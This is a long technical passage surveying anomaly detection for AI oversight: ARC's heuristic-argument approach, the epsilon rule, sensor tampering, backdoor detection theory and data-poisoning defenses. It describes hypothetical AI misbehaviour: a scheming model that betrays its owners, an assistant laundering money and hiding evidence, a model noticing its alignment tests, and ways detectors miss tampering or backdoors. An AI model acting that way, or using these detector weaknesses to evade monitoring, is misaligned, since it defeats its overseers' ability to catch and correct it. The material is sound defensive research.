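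A proof would be the ideal mechanistic explanation, but nobody expects to prove that a large network's weights give rise to stable diamonds. ARC instead wants what it calls a heuristic argument, which supports a reasonable estimate without guaranteeing it. Further arguments can overturn it. Heuristic arguments rely mainly on the presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as unrelated until someone points out how they are related.

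Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives an example from number theory, which is to estimate the share of whole numbers k between e¹⁰⁰ and e¹⁰¹ for which k and k + 2 are both prime. About 1% of the numbers in this range are prime, so if the two events are independent, the answer is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. But a prime of this size is odd, so if k is prime, k + 2 is odd too. This doubles the chance that k + 2 is prime and raises the estimate to 0.02%. A prime k is also not a multiple of 3, which raises the chance that k + 2 is a multiple of 3 from a third to a half and lowers the estimate to 0.015%. Each observation corrects the presumption of independence in one respect, and the estimate still relies on it in all others.

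The same procedure can in principle run through a neural network. Xu described it to Filan: start with the average of each input, carry the averages forward layer by layer, and take the average of a product to be the product of the averages. When somebody points out that A and B are correlated, the estimate becomes

E[AB] = E[A] E[B] + Cov(A, B)

Suppose an activation is +1 on half the runs and −1 on the other half. Its average is 0, so a first estimate of the average of its square is 0 × 0 = 0, although the square is always 1. Including the activation's variance, which is 1, corrects the estimate. An explanation of the network's behavior is then a set of such corrections that together make the estimate match what the network does.

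### A circuit with two reasons for the same output

Neyman's thesis shows how to use an explanation on a single run. A circuit C takes three positive integers a, b and c, and outputs 1 if max(a, b) = max(b, c). This usually happens because b is at least as large as the other two, so both maximums equal b. It can also happen because a and c are equal. For numbers drawn at random from 1 to 100, the first reason applies on 33.8% of runs, and the second applies without the first on only 0.5%.

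Let π be the argument "if b is at least as large as a and c, then C outputs 1". Let G be an estimator that takes a circuit and some arguments and estimates the circuit's output using only those arguments.

| a, b, c | max(a, b) and max(b, c) | Actual output | Estimate given π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 8, 5 | 8 and 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 7, 2, 7 | 7 and 7 | 1 | close to 0 |
| 7, 2, 5 | 7 and 5 | 0 | close to 0 |

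It would be trivial to run the circuit on 7, 2, 7 and see that the output is 1. G deliberately doesn't do this. Its job is to report what follows from π, and π is silent about the case where a equals c. The gap between the actual output and the estimate reveals that the circuit reached its answer in the less common way. In general, if π explains why f is high on the trusted set, a new run x\* is anomalous when

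f(x\*) is high but G(f(x\*) | π) is low.

Neyman imagines a financial assistant that earns a reward whenever it makes a profit and its actions pass a legality check. On the trusted set, it profits from good trades. If it later launders money and hides the evidence, the reward is just as high, but the explanation built from good trades should predict a low reward.

This G is hypothetical, and there are limits on which properties a fast version could have. Neyman gives a fast algorithm with two desirable properties. Its estimate for a circuit is the average of its estimates for the two circuits made by fixing any one input bit at 0 and at 1. Its estimates also satisfy any linear inequality between circuits' chances of outputting 1, if it is given a proof of that inequality. A natural third requirement is that every estimated probability lie between 0 and 1. Neyman proves that no fast algorithm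 can have all three properties unless P = PP, which would mean that computers could quickly count the solutions to any logical formula. Almost no computer scientist believes this. The proof shows how to use an estimator with all three properties to do this counting.

We also need a way to find π. For the small circuit, a person can see both reasons, but in general, finding such arguments is as hard as finding proofs. Neyman hopes that networks are a special case, because gradient descent builds them step by step and a similar process could build the explanation at the same time.

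### The epsilon rule

A real explanation would contain many reasons, and the developer wouldn't know which of them are bad. Even with a carefully prepared trusted set, the model may give tampering some small probability, so the best explanation of its predictions could include tampering among the reasons. The Alignment Research Center's answer is a rule that assumes the worst. It is easiest to state if the reasons are separate and each accounts for a known share of the effect, which is a simplification:

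1. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the total share the bad reasons could have on the trusted set.
2. Call a set of reasons plausibly good if it explains at least 1 − ε of the effect there.
3. For a new run, work out how much of the output each plausibly good set explains, and take the smallest amount. If it is low, raise an alarm.

The good reasons together must explain at least 1 − ε of the effect, so the true set of good reasons is always among the plausibly good sets. If a new output depends entirely on a bad reason, the true good set explains none of it, and the minimum is zero. The rule therefore can't miss such a run, provided ε is large enough. If the good reasons account for 70% of an output and tampering for the rest, the minimum is at most 0.7.

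Suppose the diamond appears safe on camera for four reasons, with these invented shares:

| Reason | Share | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0003 | ε = 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes near the vault | 0.6 | pass | pass | pass |
| A guard turns visitors away | 0.3994 | pass | pass | pass |
| A cleaner lifts the diamond and puts it back | 0.0005 | alarm | pass | pass |
| Somebody tampers with the camera | 0.0001 | alarm | alarm | pass |

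With ε at 0.001, a plausibly good set must explain at least 0.999 of the effect. The first two reasons explain 0.9994, so a set can omit both the cleaner and the tampering, and the rule flags both. With ε at 0.0003, the threshold is 0.9997. The first two reasons fall short of this even with the tampering added, which brings the total to 0.9995, but adding the cleaner instead brings it to 0.9999. A set can then omit only the tampering, so the rule flags only that. With ε at 0.00005, only the full list of four reasons meets the threshold, so the rule treats tampering as normal.

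Any ε that is at least 0.0001 and less than 0.0005 gives the right result here, but a developer would have to choose a value in that range without knowing how common tampering and the cleaner are on the trusted set. The rule uses rarity as its only sign that something is bad. If tampering were more common than the cleaner on the trusted set, no ε would work, because any value large enough to leave out the tampering would also allow the cleaner to be left out instead.

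Neyman's circuit behaves the same way. With numbers from 1 to 100, the case where only a = c holds accounts for about 1.4% of all outputs of 1. An ε of 2% therefore flags the input 7, 2, 7, but an ε of 1% does not.

Rare reasons can also cause false alarms when there are many of them. The Alignment Research Center considers a behavior with a billion equally important causes and an ε of one in a billion. A plausibly good set could leave out any one of these causes, so every run would raise an alarm, even the ordinary ones. The Center considers this manageable because one can make ε smaller or have the AI choose plans whose reasons occur in roughly their usual proportions.

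A more basic requirement is a limit on what counts as a reason. Without one, someone could offer the explanation "the diamond appears safe on every run except this one", which covers nearly all of the effect and leaves out any chosen run. A rule that allowed such explanations would flag every run. Reasons must therefore be chosen like terms from a sum, without sorting individual runs into good and bad. Enforcing this limit in a real network would require a formal definition of an explanation, which ARC was still looking for.

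### Harmless novelty

False alarms can be rare as long as new runs come from the same source as the trusted ones. Xu argues that if a million trusted runs are clean, they probably include any mechanism that occurs much more often than once in a million runs. A developer could then flag every run that uses a new mechanism, inspect it, and add the harmless cases to the trusted set, with a false-positive rate of around one in a million.

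The first attempted robbery violates this assumption. A new defense and tampering both have a share of zero on the trusted set, so no choice of ε separates them.

Xu describes the goal as having the diamond appear on camera for the normal reason but be in the vault for any reason. Only the last part of the causal path, from the diamond to the sensors, has to be the usual one. ARC proposes identifying that part by tracing the readings of two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, back to their common cause.

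Suppose the diamond is present on half the trusted runs, so each sensor is on half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would be on 25% of the time. Instead, both are on 50% of the time, and the diamond explains the difference. The modified rule considers explanations that account for at least 1 − ε of this joint pattern on the trusted set and for each sensor separately on the new run. Among those, it chooses the one that explains as little as possible of why both sensors are on together.

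Xu illustrated this for Filan with five levers that each cost a dollar to pull. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber. The fourth turns on the camera's "diamond" signal, and the fifth turns on the plate's. A system looking for the cheapest way to turn on both sensors will pull levers four and five.

- **Wall.** To explain either sensor, one has to say that the wall kept the diamond in place and that the diamond set off the sensor. The trusted runs already force every explanation to include the fact that a diamond sets off both sensors together. The joint reading follows, and there is no alarm.
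- **Tampering.** Two separate faults explain the two sensors. If each fault occurred independently on one trusted run in a thousand, both occurred together on about one in a million. An explanation can leave out the combination at almost no cost on the trusted set, but it then fails to explain the new joint reading. The rule raises an alarm.

Filan objected that an AI which wants both sensors to show a diamond is itself a common cause of the two readings. Xu replied that an explanation has to go through the particular action, which still manipulates one sensor and then the other, though he granted that this part was confusing. In the ARC essay's approach, an explanation can include the link from the robber to each sensor and leave out the link from the robber to the correlation between them. This works only if explanations can be divided that finely, and ARC set the idea aside until it knew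 more about what explanations look like.

Another possible repair uses the tendency of half-finished tampering to make the sensors contradict each other. Without lever five, the tampering plan leaves the camera showing a diamond while the plate registers nothing. Removing a lever from the wall plan lets the robber in, but both sensors correctly show that the diamond is gone. One could have the model predict the sensor readings for many partial versions of a plan, and treat any contradiction between sensors as a sign of tampering.

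This test doesn't require a list of usual reasons, but it has weaknesses. A plan with 30 steps has about a billion partial versions, so the test would need an efficient way to search them. It can also miss delegated tampering. If the plan's only step is to hire somebody to fake both sensors, removing that step leaves no contradiction. The test can also wrongly flag a model that protects both sensors from the robber, because removing half of the protection leaves one sensor faked and the other accurate. Deleting parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan might expose the hired accomplice's separate steps. But explanations also contain facts such as "gravity is constant", and it is unclear what the sensors should show when such a fact is deleted.

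### Cases that strain the definition

One way to settle what is usual is to compare the model's answers with those of a second model. Suppose a slow model T is trustworthy when it reasons at length, and a faster model U has learned to give the same answers. An anomaly is then any run on which U's answer differs from the one T would have given. The detector has to find these runs in roughly the time U takes, since running T every time would lose the speed gained by using U.

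This makes the question exact but leaves open how to use T. The natural method, matching parts of U to parts of T and checking whether they continue to agree, fails when U has no parts that correspond to T's. In chess, for example, suppose T is a program that searches every possible continuation to the end of the game and U is a strong neural network. They often choose the same move, but there is no reason to expect anything inside U to correspond to T's search, so comparing their parts won't reveal when U deliberately plays a bad move.

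The example is extreme because nobody could run that T, but a milder version seems likely in practice, where T writes out pages of reasoning and U answers at once. If the models can also search the web, an explanation of why they agree has to include facts about what is on the web. Still, a U that reliably matches T must contain enough information to predict T's answers, so a fast detector isn't impossible in principle. That information is hard to find when U's reports of it are no longer honest.

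A second case takes harmless novelty to an extreme. A robber sends a swarm of nanobots to carry off the diamond, and the AI protecting it builds its own swarm, which shoots them down. The diamond drops back into place. Under the plain ε rule, the diamond did not stay in the vault for the usual reason, so the detector treats the rescue like a theft. The two-sensor rule would avoid this mistake, because the diamond really is there and sets off both sensors in the ordinary way. The case is therefore more an objection to the plain rule than to the two-sensor rule, though nobody knows how to carry out the latter. It is also unclear how strange an event must be to cause a false alarm. A detector might react only to nanobots, or it might react whenever a robber brings an unfamiliar drill, and this can't be tested without an algorithm.

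A harder case is a scheming model that always does whatever will bring it the most power in the long run. It behaves well during training and one day betrays its owners, both from the same motive, so in one sense the betrayal happens for the usual reason. Defining "reason" broadly enough to include this motive would let the betrayal go undetected, but a narrower definition would again cause false alarms.

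The ARC essay answers that the model's answers vary on the trusted set because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to report them honestly stays fixed. At the betrayal, that decision changes. The ε rule also favors the narrow reading automatically, because it takes the least that any plausibly good explanation covers. "The model reports what it believes" explains the trusted runs without mentioning power, but does not explain the betrayal. The rule should therefore raise an alarm, for the same reason that Xu expected one when the check for day 50 first came out differently.

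Xu granted that such a rule also flags harmless changes. This may be acceptable for catching betrayal, since people can examine the flagged run before the model acts. The rule has a worse problem if the schemer was already taking small subversive steps that nobody noticed. If those steps account for more than ε of the effect on the trusted set, every plausibly good explanation must include some of the reasoning behind them, and a later betrayal that uses the same reasoning can pass as normal.

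All of these cases assume that somebody can decide how far an explanation should go. A language model given "Barack" will often predict "Obama". Nothing inside the network explains this beyond the fact that the words occur together in its training text, so that fact has to be a starting point for the explanation. But "the model behaves well when people ask it to" must not be a starting point, because deception could produce the same regularity. An explanation can also go too far. If a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon circles the Earth, but has not learned any theory that connects them, a search for the best explanation could use all its resources rediscovering gravity.

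One reason for hope is that training somehow settles which facts a network memorizes and which it derives from others, so a well-designed search for explanations might settle on the same division. But training only has to find whatever predicts well, while the search has to expose scheming even when doing so makes nothing simpler or more accurate.

A researcher at ARC, writing in a personal capacity in 2026, treats facts about the world differently from facts about the model. How often people want help with homework, for example, can't be worked out from the weights, so it has to be learned from data. He argues that this is fairly safe because, poisoned data aside, nothing has optimized the world to fool us, whereas training has optimized the model's weights to look good and possibly to deceive. The distinction is harder to make for facts about the world that the model has absorbed into its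 weights.

### When two mechanisms can be told apart

Even a perfect definition is useful only if a fast procedure can apply it. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* takes its hardest example from tests for prime numbers. The Fermat test picks a number a smaller than n, computes aⁿ and divides by n. If the remainder is a, then n passes. Primes always pass, and most other numbers fail within a few tries. For example, 15 fails with a = 2, because 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every a. This is because of a coincidence: subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560.

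A prime and 561 pass the Fermat test for different reasons, and the test alone can't distinguish them. If an AI used the test to search for a prime with an unusual extra property, it might return a composite number like 561, much as a planner might return a plan that fakes the camera footage.

The Rabin–Miller test improves on the Fermat test by also examining intermediate steps. With a = 2, it finds that 2¹⁴⁰ leaves a remainder of 67 when divided by 561, and that 67² leaves a remainder of 1. If n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and n − 1, so 561 can't be prime. Mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before they found tests like this in the 1970s, and ARC knows of no automatic way to derive such a test from the Fermat test. Similarly, a network could learn to predict outcomes that look good even if neither the network nor anyone else has a quick way to tell the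 real ones from the faked ones.

The essay gives no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known fast procedure can tell apart, but its author thinks there is only about a 20% chance that a general principle strong enough to rule out sensor tampering is true. If the principle is false, the problem extends well beyond anomaly detection, because interpretability couldn't recognize tampering either if no efficient procedure for recognizing it existed. People would then have to rely on other assumptions, such as that they can make faking the sensors harder than doing the task.

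More is known about backdoors. Christiano and colleagues worked out when the defender can win the game against the attacker. Let s be the largest share of inputs on which the attacker may change the function. Let d be the VC dimension of the function class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. For rules of the form "output 1 if x is above some threshold", d is 1, because such rules can give a single point either label but can't give 1 to the lower of two points and 0 to the higher.

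For a defender with unlimited computing time, the best guaranteed chance of winning is roughly

1 − (a constant) × d × s

and never less than one half, which is what guessing achieves. Reliable defense is therefore possible only when s is much smaller than 1/d. The winning strategy is to collect examples of the function's behavior, learn a fresh function from them, and check whether it agrees with the original on the suspicious input. A backdoor that changes very few inputs will rarely appear among the examples, so the fresh function tends to give the unaltered answer. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote.

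Real defenders have limited time, which changes the picture:

| Class of functions | What Christiano and colleagues proved |
|---|---|
| Any class that a fast algorithm can learn from examples | A fast defense exists |
| Decision trees of moderate size, with uniformly random inputs | A defense exists that takes about as long as evaluating the tree once |
| All logical circuits of moderate size | No fast defense exists, under common cryptographic assumptions |

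The last result relies on obfuscation, which scrambles a circuit so that no fast observer can learn anything from its construction beyond what the circuit does. An attacker can scramble the original and the backdoored circuit so that they look alike, even to a defender who has the trigger. This rules out a fast detector that works on every circuit. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic scrambling, though the paper considers it much more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in a looser sense. Someone who had the key used to build the scrambled circuit could easily detect the trigger, and ARC hopes that watching a network's training would give defenders a similar advantage.

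The defense for decision trees comes closest to mechanistic anomaly detection. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and branches until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. A random input has a one in 2³⁰ chance of reaching any given leaf at depth 30, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves it ends up at depth 30 or deeper less than once in a million runs. A backdoor that changes the answer for very few inputs needs a deep leaf in either the original tree or the altered one, and the original tree rarely sends a random input to such a leaf. The defender therefore only has to check how deep the current input's path to its answer went, without using any other runs.

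For other functions, checking whether any single component receives an unusual combination of inputs can fail to reveal a backdoor. Thomas Read found an example, which the paper includes. The original formula outputs 1 when the last two of n bits are both 1. The backdoored version also outputs 1 when the first n − 1 bits are all 1 and the last is 0. Read wrote the backdoored formula so that, on random inputs, every component receives each possible combination at least one time in eight. The trigger therefore causes nothing rare at any single component. Written another way, the same formula has a part that is active only once in 2ⁿ⁻¹ random inputs, which makes the backdoor obvious. A detector that examines neurons one at a time could miss a backdoor for the same reason.

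### ARC changes its priorities

Xu told Filan in 2023 that the most likely outcome was that none of this would work. By 2026, ARC had moved most of its effort to a related problem. According to Xu, ARC now plans to estimate, by reasoning from a model's weights, how often the model will cause a catastrophe, and then to train it until the estimate is acceptably low. The central rule is never to assume that a model's unchecked behavior resembles the behavior someone has checked.

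He illustrates the rule with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose that of 1,000 numbers checked, 600 score +1 and 400 score −1. Their scores add up to 200, so ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 200/1,000, or 0.2. ARC's kind of estimator presumes that the scores average zero and are unrelated, so it doesn't use the 1,000 results to predict the rest. Its estimate is 200/2³⁰, or about 0.0000002. If the unchecked numbers do follow a pattern, someone has to give the estimator an argument for it. Under the same rule, an AI model's good behavior on 1,000 tests is evidence about those tests only.

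ARC has made some progress on this version of the problem. For simple networks with random weights, it has an algorithm that estimates the average output with less computation than sampling. Trained networks are harder because training puts structure into the weights that the estimator has to account for, and the researcher says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is now an optional part of the plan and mostly on hold. The researcher thinks it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking if it worked. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but he can't say how it would work, and nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture. Anyone building a detector today therefore has to work without the estimator G and the list of reasons. They use a collection of trusted runs in place of the explanation, and some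 measurable difference from those runs in place of the unexplained part of the output.

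## Collecting trusted runs

Trusted runs can be hard to get, as Keenan and colleagues admit, because the mechanism behind each one has to be normal. Keeping only the runs with correct answers does little to ensure that.

Discarding runs with wrong answers can leave most shortcut runs in the trusted set. Suppose a model answers 10% of questions by a shortcut that is right 70% of the time, and reasons properly on the rest, getting 95% of them right. Out of 1,000 runs, 70 correct answers come from the shortcut and 855 from proper reasoning. Discarding the wrong answers lowers the share of shortcut runs only from 10% to 7.6%. If the shortcut were right as often as the reasoning, the share wouldn't change.

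A trusted set chosen by correctness can mix runs that reach the right answer by different mechanisms, and these runs can look quite different inside the model. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer truthfully when the prompt contained certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others. In Mistral 7B, a standard detector separated the two kinds of run with an average AUROC of 0.828 on questions where the faulty rule happens to give the right answer, and 0.790 on questions where it gives a wrong one.

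### Grounds for trust

One option is to collect trusted runs from easy cases. Johnston and colleagues used the easiest quarter of their questions, and only with names that they had trained the model to answer truthfully. That training gave them good reason to trust the mechanism. A developer with an ordinary model can rely only on the questions being easy. People can check easy answers more reliably, but a model may recall an easy answer from memory and have to work out a hard one, in which case the trusted runs don't show how it normally handles hard questions.

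Defenders can also control where the inputs come from. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) suggests that they take and label their own photographs. Its defense can work with 250 to 2,000 clean pictures for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Using their own photographs keeps out an attacker's trigger, but not a shortcut that the model learned by itself, such as recognizing airplanes by the blue sky. A model may also behave differently because it detects the controlled conditions, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in its alignment tests.

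Independent inspection can miss most of the poisoned data. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) gave 48 professional annotators sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, 10% of them poisoned. The annotators caught about 90% of the poisoned pictures when the attack changed the labels. When it changed only the pictures, they missed over 86%, which is little better than guessing. They also rejected 9% of the clean pictures.

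The annotators could see only pictures and labels. To check the mechanism, a developer has to change something and see whether the answer stays the same. In the pharmacy exam, she could convert all the files again with uniform spacing and discard any run whose answer changes. This would catch reliance on the double space even if she had never noticed it, but not reliance on a cue that the conversion preserves.

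### When there is only a mixed pool

*BhashaGuard* (2026), which studies poisoned Hindi language models, distinguishes defenders who have a separate clean dataset from those who have only the trained model and its possibly poisoned training data. The second group must assume something else, usually that anomalies are rare. Most of the methods below were designed to clean training data, but they are also relevant to collecting trusted runs, because running the network on each training example produces a pool of runs.

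*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) finds the direction in which the pool's activations vary most and removes the examples that lie furthest along it. This method fails when the anomalies differ from the rest in a direction where normal runs hardly vary. Suppose normal runs have a variance of 100 in direction A and 1 in direction B, and 5% of the pool is shifted by 5 units in B. The shift raises the variance in B to only about 2.2, so the method still picks A, where the anomalies look ordinary.

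Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, addressed this as follows:

1. They trained a model on the suspect data and recorded a middle layer's activations for every example with the label under attack.
2. They projected these activations onto a smaller number of directions, k.
3. They estimated the mean and covariance of the clean majority with robust statistics, which limit how far a few bad points can pull the estimate.
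4. They rescaled the pool so that the clean majority would have a variance of 1 in every direction. This is called whitening.
5. They scored every example, removed one and a half times the expected number of poisoned ones, and retrained the model.

In the example, whitening with the robust estimate leaves A with a variance of 1 and B with 2.2, so B now stands out. Whitening with the covariance of the whole pool would give both directions a variance of 1 and hide the anomalies again. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) proves that this failure can occur in general.

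For a whitened activation h, the score is

score = hᵀQh / trace(Q), where Q = exp(α(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1))

Here S is the covariance of the whitened pool, I is the identity matrix and ‖S‖ is the largest variance in any direction. With α = 0, all directions count equally. As α grows, the score depends more on the direction with the most excess variance. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4.

One test used 5,000 clean pictures and 125 poisoned ones carrying three different one-pixel triggers. The method removed none of the poisoned pictures without whitening and 37 with ordinary whitening. With robust whitening it removed 123, and the backdoor no longer worked. But the defender has to know roughly what share of the pictures is poisoned.

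The method has limits against newer attacks. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on four that leave every label correct. The paper's own method starts from 22 verified pictures, two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones, and classifies every other picture as clean or poisoned according to which of these it resembles.

| Attack | Success without defense | After SPECTRE | After SAGE |
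|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 12% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 90% | 27% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 56% | 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 76% | 34% |

Two verified anomalies thus helped a good deal, though a developer worried about unknown anomalies won't have any.

A trusted set can be built from a small part of the pool, as long as that part is clean. Zeng and colleagues split the pool so that a model trained on one part does badly on the other, and report subsets with no poisoned pictures under a wide range of attacks. Simpler automated methods were sometimes worse than random selection. Against the Narcissus attack, all 100 pictures that one method chose from the target class were poisoned, while a random choice would have been 90% clean. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) also splits the pool, then passes the clean part to defenses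 that normally require a clean set.

Other work tries not to rely on poisoned examples being rare. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores each example separately. The score measures how widely the change that the example would make to a language model's final layer is spread over different directions. The method caught every poisoned example in pools that were 1% to 90% poisoned, whereas two clustering methods did badly once most examples were poisoned. On one of the four datasets, however, over 40% of the examples it flagged were clean. All the attacks tested added the same sentence with a malicious link to the answer, so the score may reflect the strange output. A mechanism that produces ordinary answers would be a harder test.

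### How many runs are enough

Many detectors need the covariance matrix of the trusted activations, which records how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together. In 4,096 dimensions, this matrix has 4,096 × 4,097 / 2 = 8,390,656 distinct entries, but 500 runs supply only about 2 million numbers to estimate them.

Measured from their average, 500 points can vary in at most 499 directions, so the estimated variance in the other 3,597 is exactly zero. The standard distance divides each squared deviation by the variance in its direction, so any deviation in those 3,597 directions makes the distance infinite. For example, two trusted runs at (1, 1) and (3, 3) vary only along the diagonal, so a normal run at (2, 2.1) gets an infinite distance because it lies slightly off the diagonal.

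Shrinkage, which has nothing to do with the shrinkage of autoencoder readings, is one remedy. A common form replaces the estimated covariance C with

(1 − λ)C + λvI

where v is the average variance. Keenan and colleagues set the shrinkage to 0.05 when they fitted the standard detector to 313 trusted runs and 4,096 further clean ones.

This makes every distance finite but adds no information. Suppose normal activations really have a variance of 1 in all 4,096 directions. The 500 runs squeeze that variation into 499 directions, each of which seems to have a variance of about 8.2. With λ = 0.05, these get 7.8 and the remaining directions get 0.05. The trusted runs then have an average squared distance of about 520, while a fresh normal run has about

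499/7.8 + 3,597/0.05 ≈ 72,000

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which usually narrows the gap. But a developer who set her threshold from the same 500 runs could still flag nearly everything.

The other remedy is to project the activations onto fewer dimensions. In 50 dimensions, the covariance has only 1,275 distinct entries, which 500 runs can estimate reasonably well. But the detector then cannot detect anything outside those 50 directions. For one of their scores, Johnston and colleagues kept only the directions in which the trusted runs vary. In the toy airplane classifier, that would discard h₂, the neuron that reveals the checkerboard.

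Hayase and colleagues faced the same trade-off with 5,000 pictures per class in 4,096 dimensions. Their robust estimator's guarantee requires roughly d²/ε² examples, where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the poisoned share. At 5% poison, that is about 6.7 billion, so they had to project the data onto a smaller number of dimensions, k. But the defense needed a k of at most about 55 against one attack and at least 85 against another. They chose k separately for each pool, trying many values and keeping the one that made the suspicious examples stand out most. This removed at least 87% of the poison in every test, whereas a fixed k of 100 removed only 4% in the worst case.

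Methods that don't estimate a covariance can work with fewer runs. Keenan and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 trusted images and improved little with more than 250, although their method also uses a second set of clean images, normally 2,500.

A small set can still leave out normal mechanisms. A mechanism that accounts for 1% of ordinary use has a 61% chance of being absent from 50 random runs, but less than a 1% chance of being absent from 500. Choosing runs deliberately also helps. Han and colleagues wrongly removed about 180–220 clean images from the training set when they took their verified clean images evenly from all classes, compared with 1,500–2,200 when they drew them at random. A random draw of 20 images from ten equally common classes misses about one class on average.

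### When normal runs look abnormal

A trusted set can be clean and large and still differ from the runs the detector will be used on. In the science questions Johnston and colleagues used, over 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", which they had not intended. With Mistral, detectors fitted to the easy questions averaged an AUROC of 0.524 on the hard ones, which is close to guessing.

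For example, suppose one direction in the activations encodes the answer, at +1 for "true" and −1 for "false", with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the answer is "true" in every trusted run, an honest "false" is 20 standard deviations from the trusted mean and adds 400 to the squared distance. An anomalous "true" that deviates by 4 standard deviations in another direction adds only 16, so the detector ranks the honest run as far more suspicious.

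A detector can still work after such a shift. The shift was equally extreme for questions about city populations, where the average AUROC was 0.909 with Mistral but only 0.494 with Llama 3.1 8B.

Topic and difficulty can cause the same problem. If the trusted pharmacy questions are all about heart drugs, a question about cancer drugs will activate features that no trusted run activated. Harder questions may also need steps that easy ones don't. A developer can reduce this harmless novelty, though never eliminate it, by collecting trusted runs for each kind of answer, topic and difficulty she expects in use. Reweighting existing runs won't help if one kind is missing.

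### How much contamination is tolerable

Keenan and colleagues tested what happens when anomalous runs get into the trusted set. They took a CIFAR-10 classifier with a backdoor whose trigger is a faint pattern blended into the whole image, and replaced 1%, 2% or 5% of the trusted set with images carrying that trigger. For comparison, they used images with a different trigger, a slight warp. They tried three versions of their score: a run's average similarity to all trusted images, its average similarity to the best-matching class, and the second version with a stricter measure of similarity.

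| Contamination | All images | Best class | Best class, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| Same trigger, 1% | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| Same trigger, 2% | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.951 |
| Same trigger, 5% | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| Different trigger, 5% | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.966 |

For the best-class score, the chance that a backdoored run looks more normal than a clean one rose from 0.3% to 12.2%, about fortyfold, although they describe the decline as graceful. This version of the score was the best on a clean set and the worst at 5% contamination. One plausible reason is that the contaminating pictures all end up in the backdoor's target class, where they make up much more than 5% of the pictures.

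The different trigger did no harm because it uses another mechanism. The test doesn't show whether the detector would still have caught runs with that trigger, which a developer with that contamination would need to know. It also covers only one network and one attack, with at most 5% of the trusted runs contaminated, while a shortcut that a model learned naturally could affect half of them.

Other methods tolerate far less contamination. Zeng and colleagues found that a detector based on image frequencies caught 99.95% of poisoned images when all 100 of its reference images were clean, but only 3.11% when one of them was poisoned.

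### Checks before building a detector

The easiest check is to tabulate the answers, topics, lengths and difficulty of the trusted runs and compare them with the same table for a sample of ordinary use. This would have exposed the problem with the science questions in minutes. For differences that are harder to see, the developer can train a simple classifier to distinguish the two samples using only their inputs and outputs. If the classifier succeeds easily, a detector is likely to react to the same differences, but the activations may still differ even if it fails.

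To check whether she has enough trusted runs, she can fit the mean and covariance on half of them and compare the average distances in the two halves. In the 500-run example above, the average distance would be far larger in the held-out half. She should split by source or date as well as at random, because a random split can put near-duplicates in both halves, which would hide the problem.

She can also check the trusted set for contamination by running a mixed-pool method on it, separately for each answer, and reading the runs that stand out. If a small, tight group of runs has something in common, she should find out why before keeping it. This check won't reveal a bad mechanism that most of the runs share, so she should also alter spacing, wording and other incidental details and see which answers change.

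Finally, she can inspect a random sample by hand. If inspectors who catch every bad run find nothing wrong in 300 runs, she can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the set is bad. If they miss 86% of the bad runs, as the annotators did with altered pictures, she can only rule out contamination above about 7% with the same confidence, which is more than the highest level Keenan and colleagues tested.

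## Scoring a run by where its activations lie

The simplest detector treats each run's activations as a point in space. The developer records the same activations on every trusted run, models where those points lie, and scores a new run by how far outside that region it falls. She needs no examples of anomalies and no theory of what the network is doing. But the method assumes that the activations will lie somewhere different when the network uses a different mechanism. Most of the evidence for the method comes from unusual or harmful inputs, whose activations may differ for simpler reasons than a change in mechanism.

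### Distance in units of spread

The standard detector in the earlier examples uses the Mahalanobis distance, which the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis published in 1936. Let μ be the average of the trusted activations and Σ their covariance matrix. A run with activations h then scores

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

If the activations don't vary together, this means dividing each deviation from the average by its standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root. Suppose two activations average 0 on trusted runs and have variances of 4 and 0.25:

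| Run | Ordinary distance from the average | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | √(16/4) = 2 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | √(4/0.25) = 4 |

The run at (0, 2) is nearer to the average but scores twice as high, because trusted runs hardly vary in that direction. The same correction helps with the toy airplane classifier if the trusted airplanes come in many sizes. If the standard deviation around the ordinary airplane is 1 for h₁ and 0.1 for h₂, the enormous airplane scores 3 and the checkerboard about 10.

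Covariance matters when activations normally rise and fall together. Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average, but the first scores 2.1 and the second 8.9, because in the second one activation is above average while the other is below. A version of the score that ignores covariance takes less compute but gives both points 2.8.

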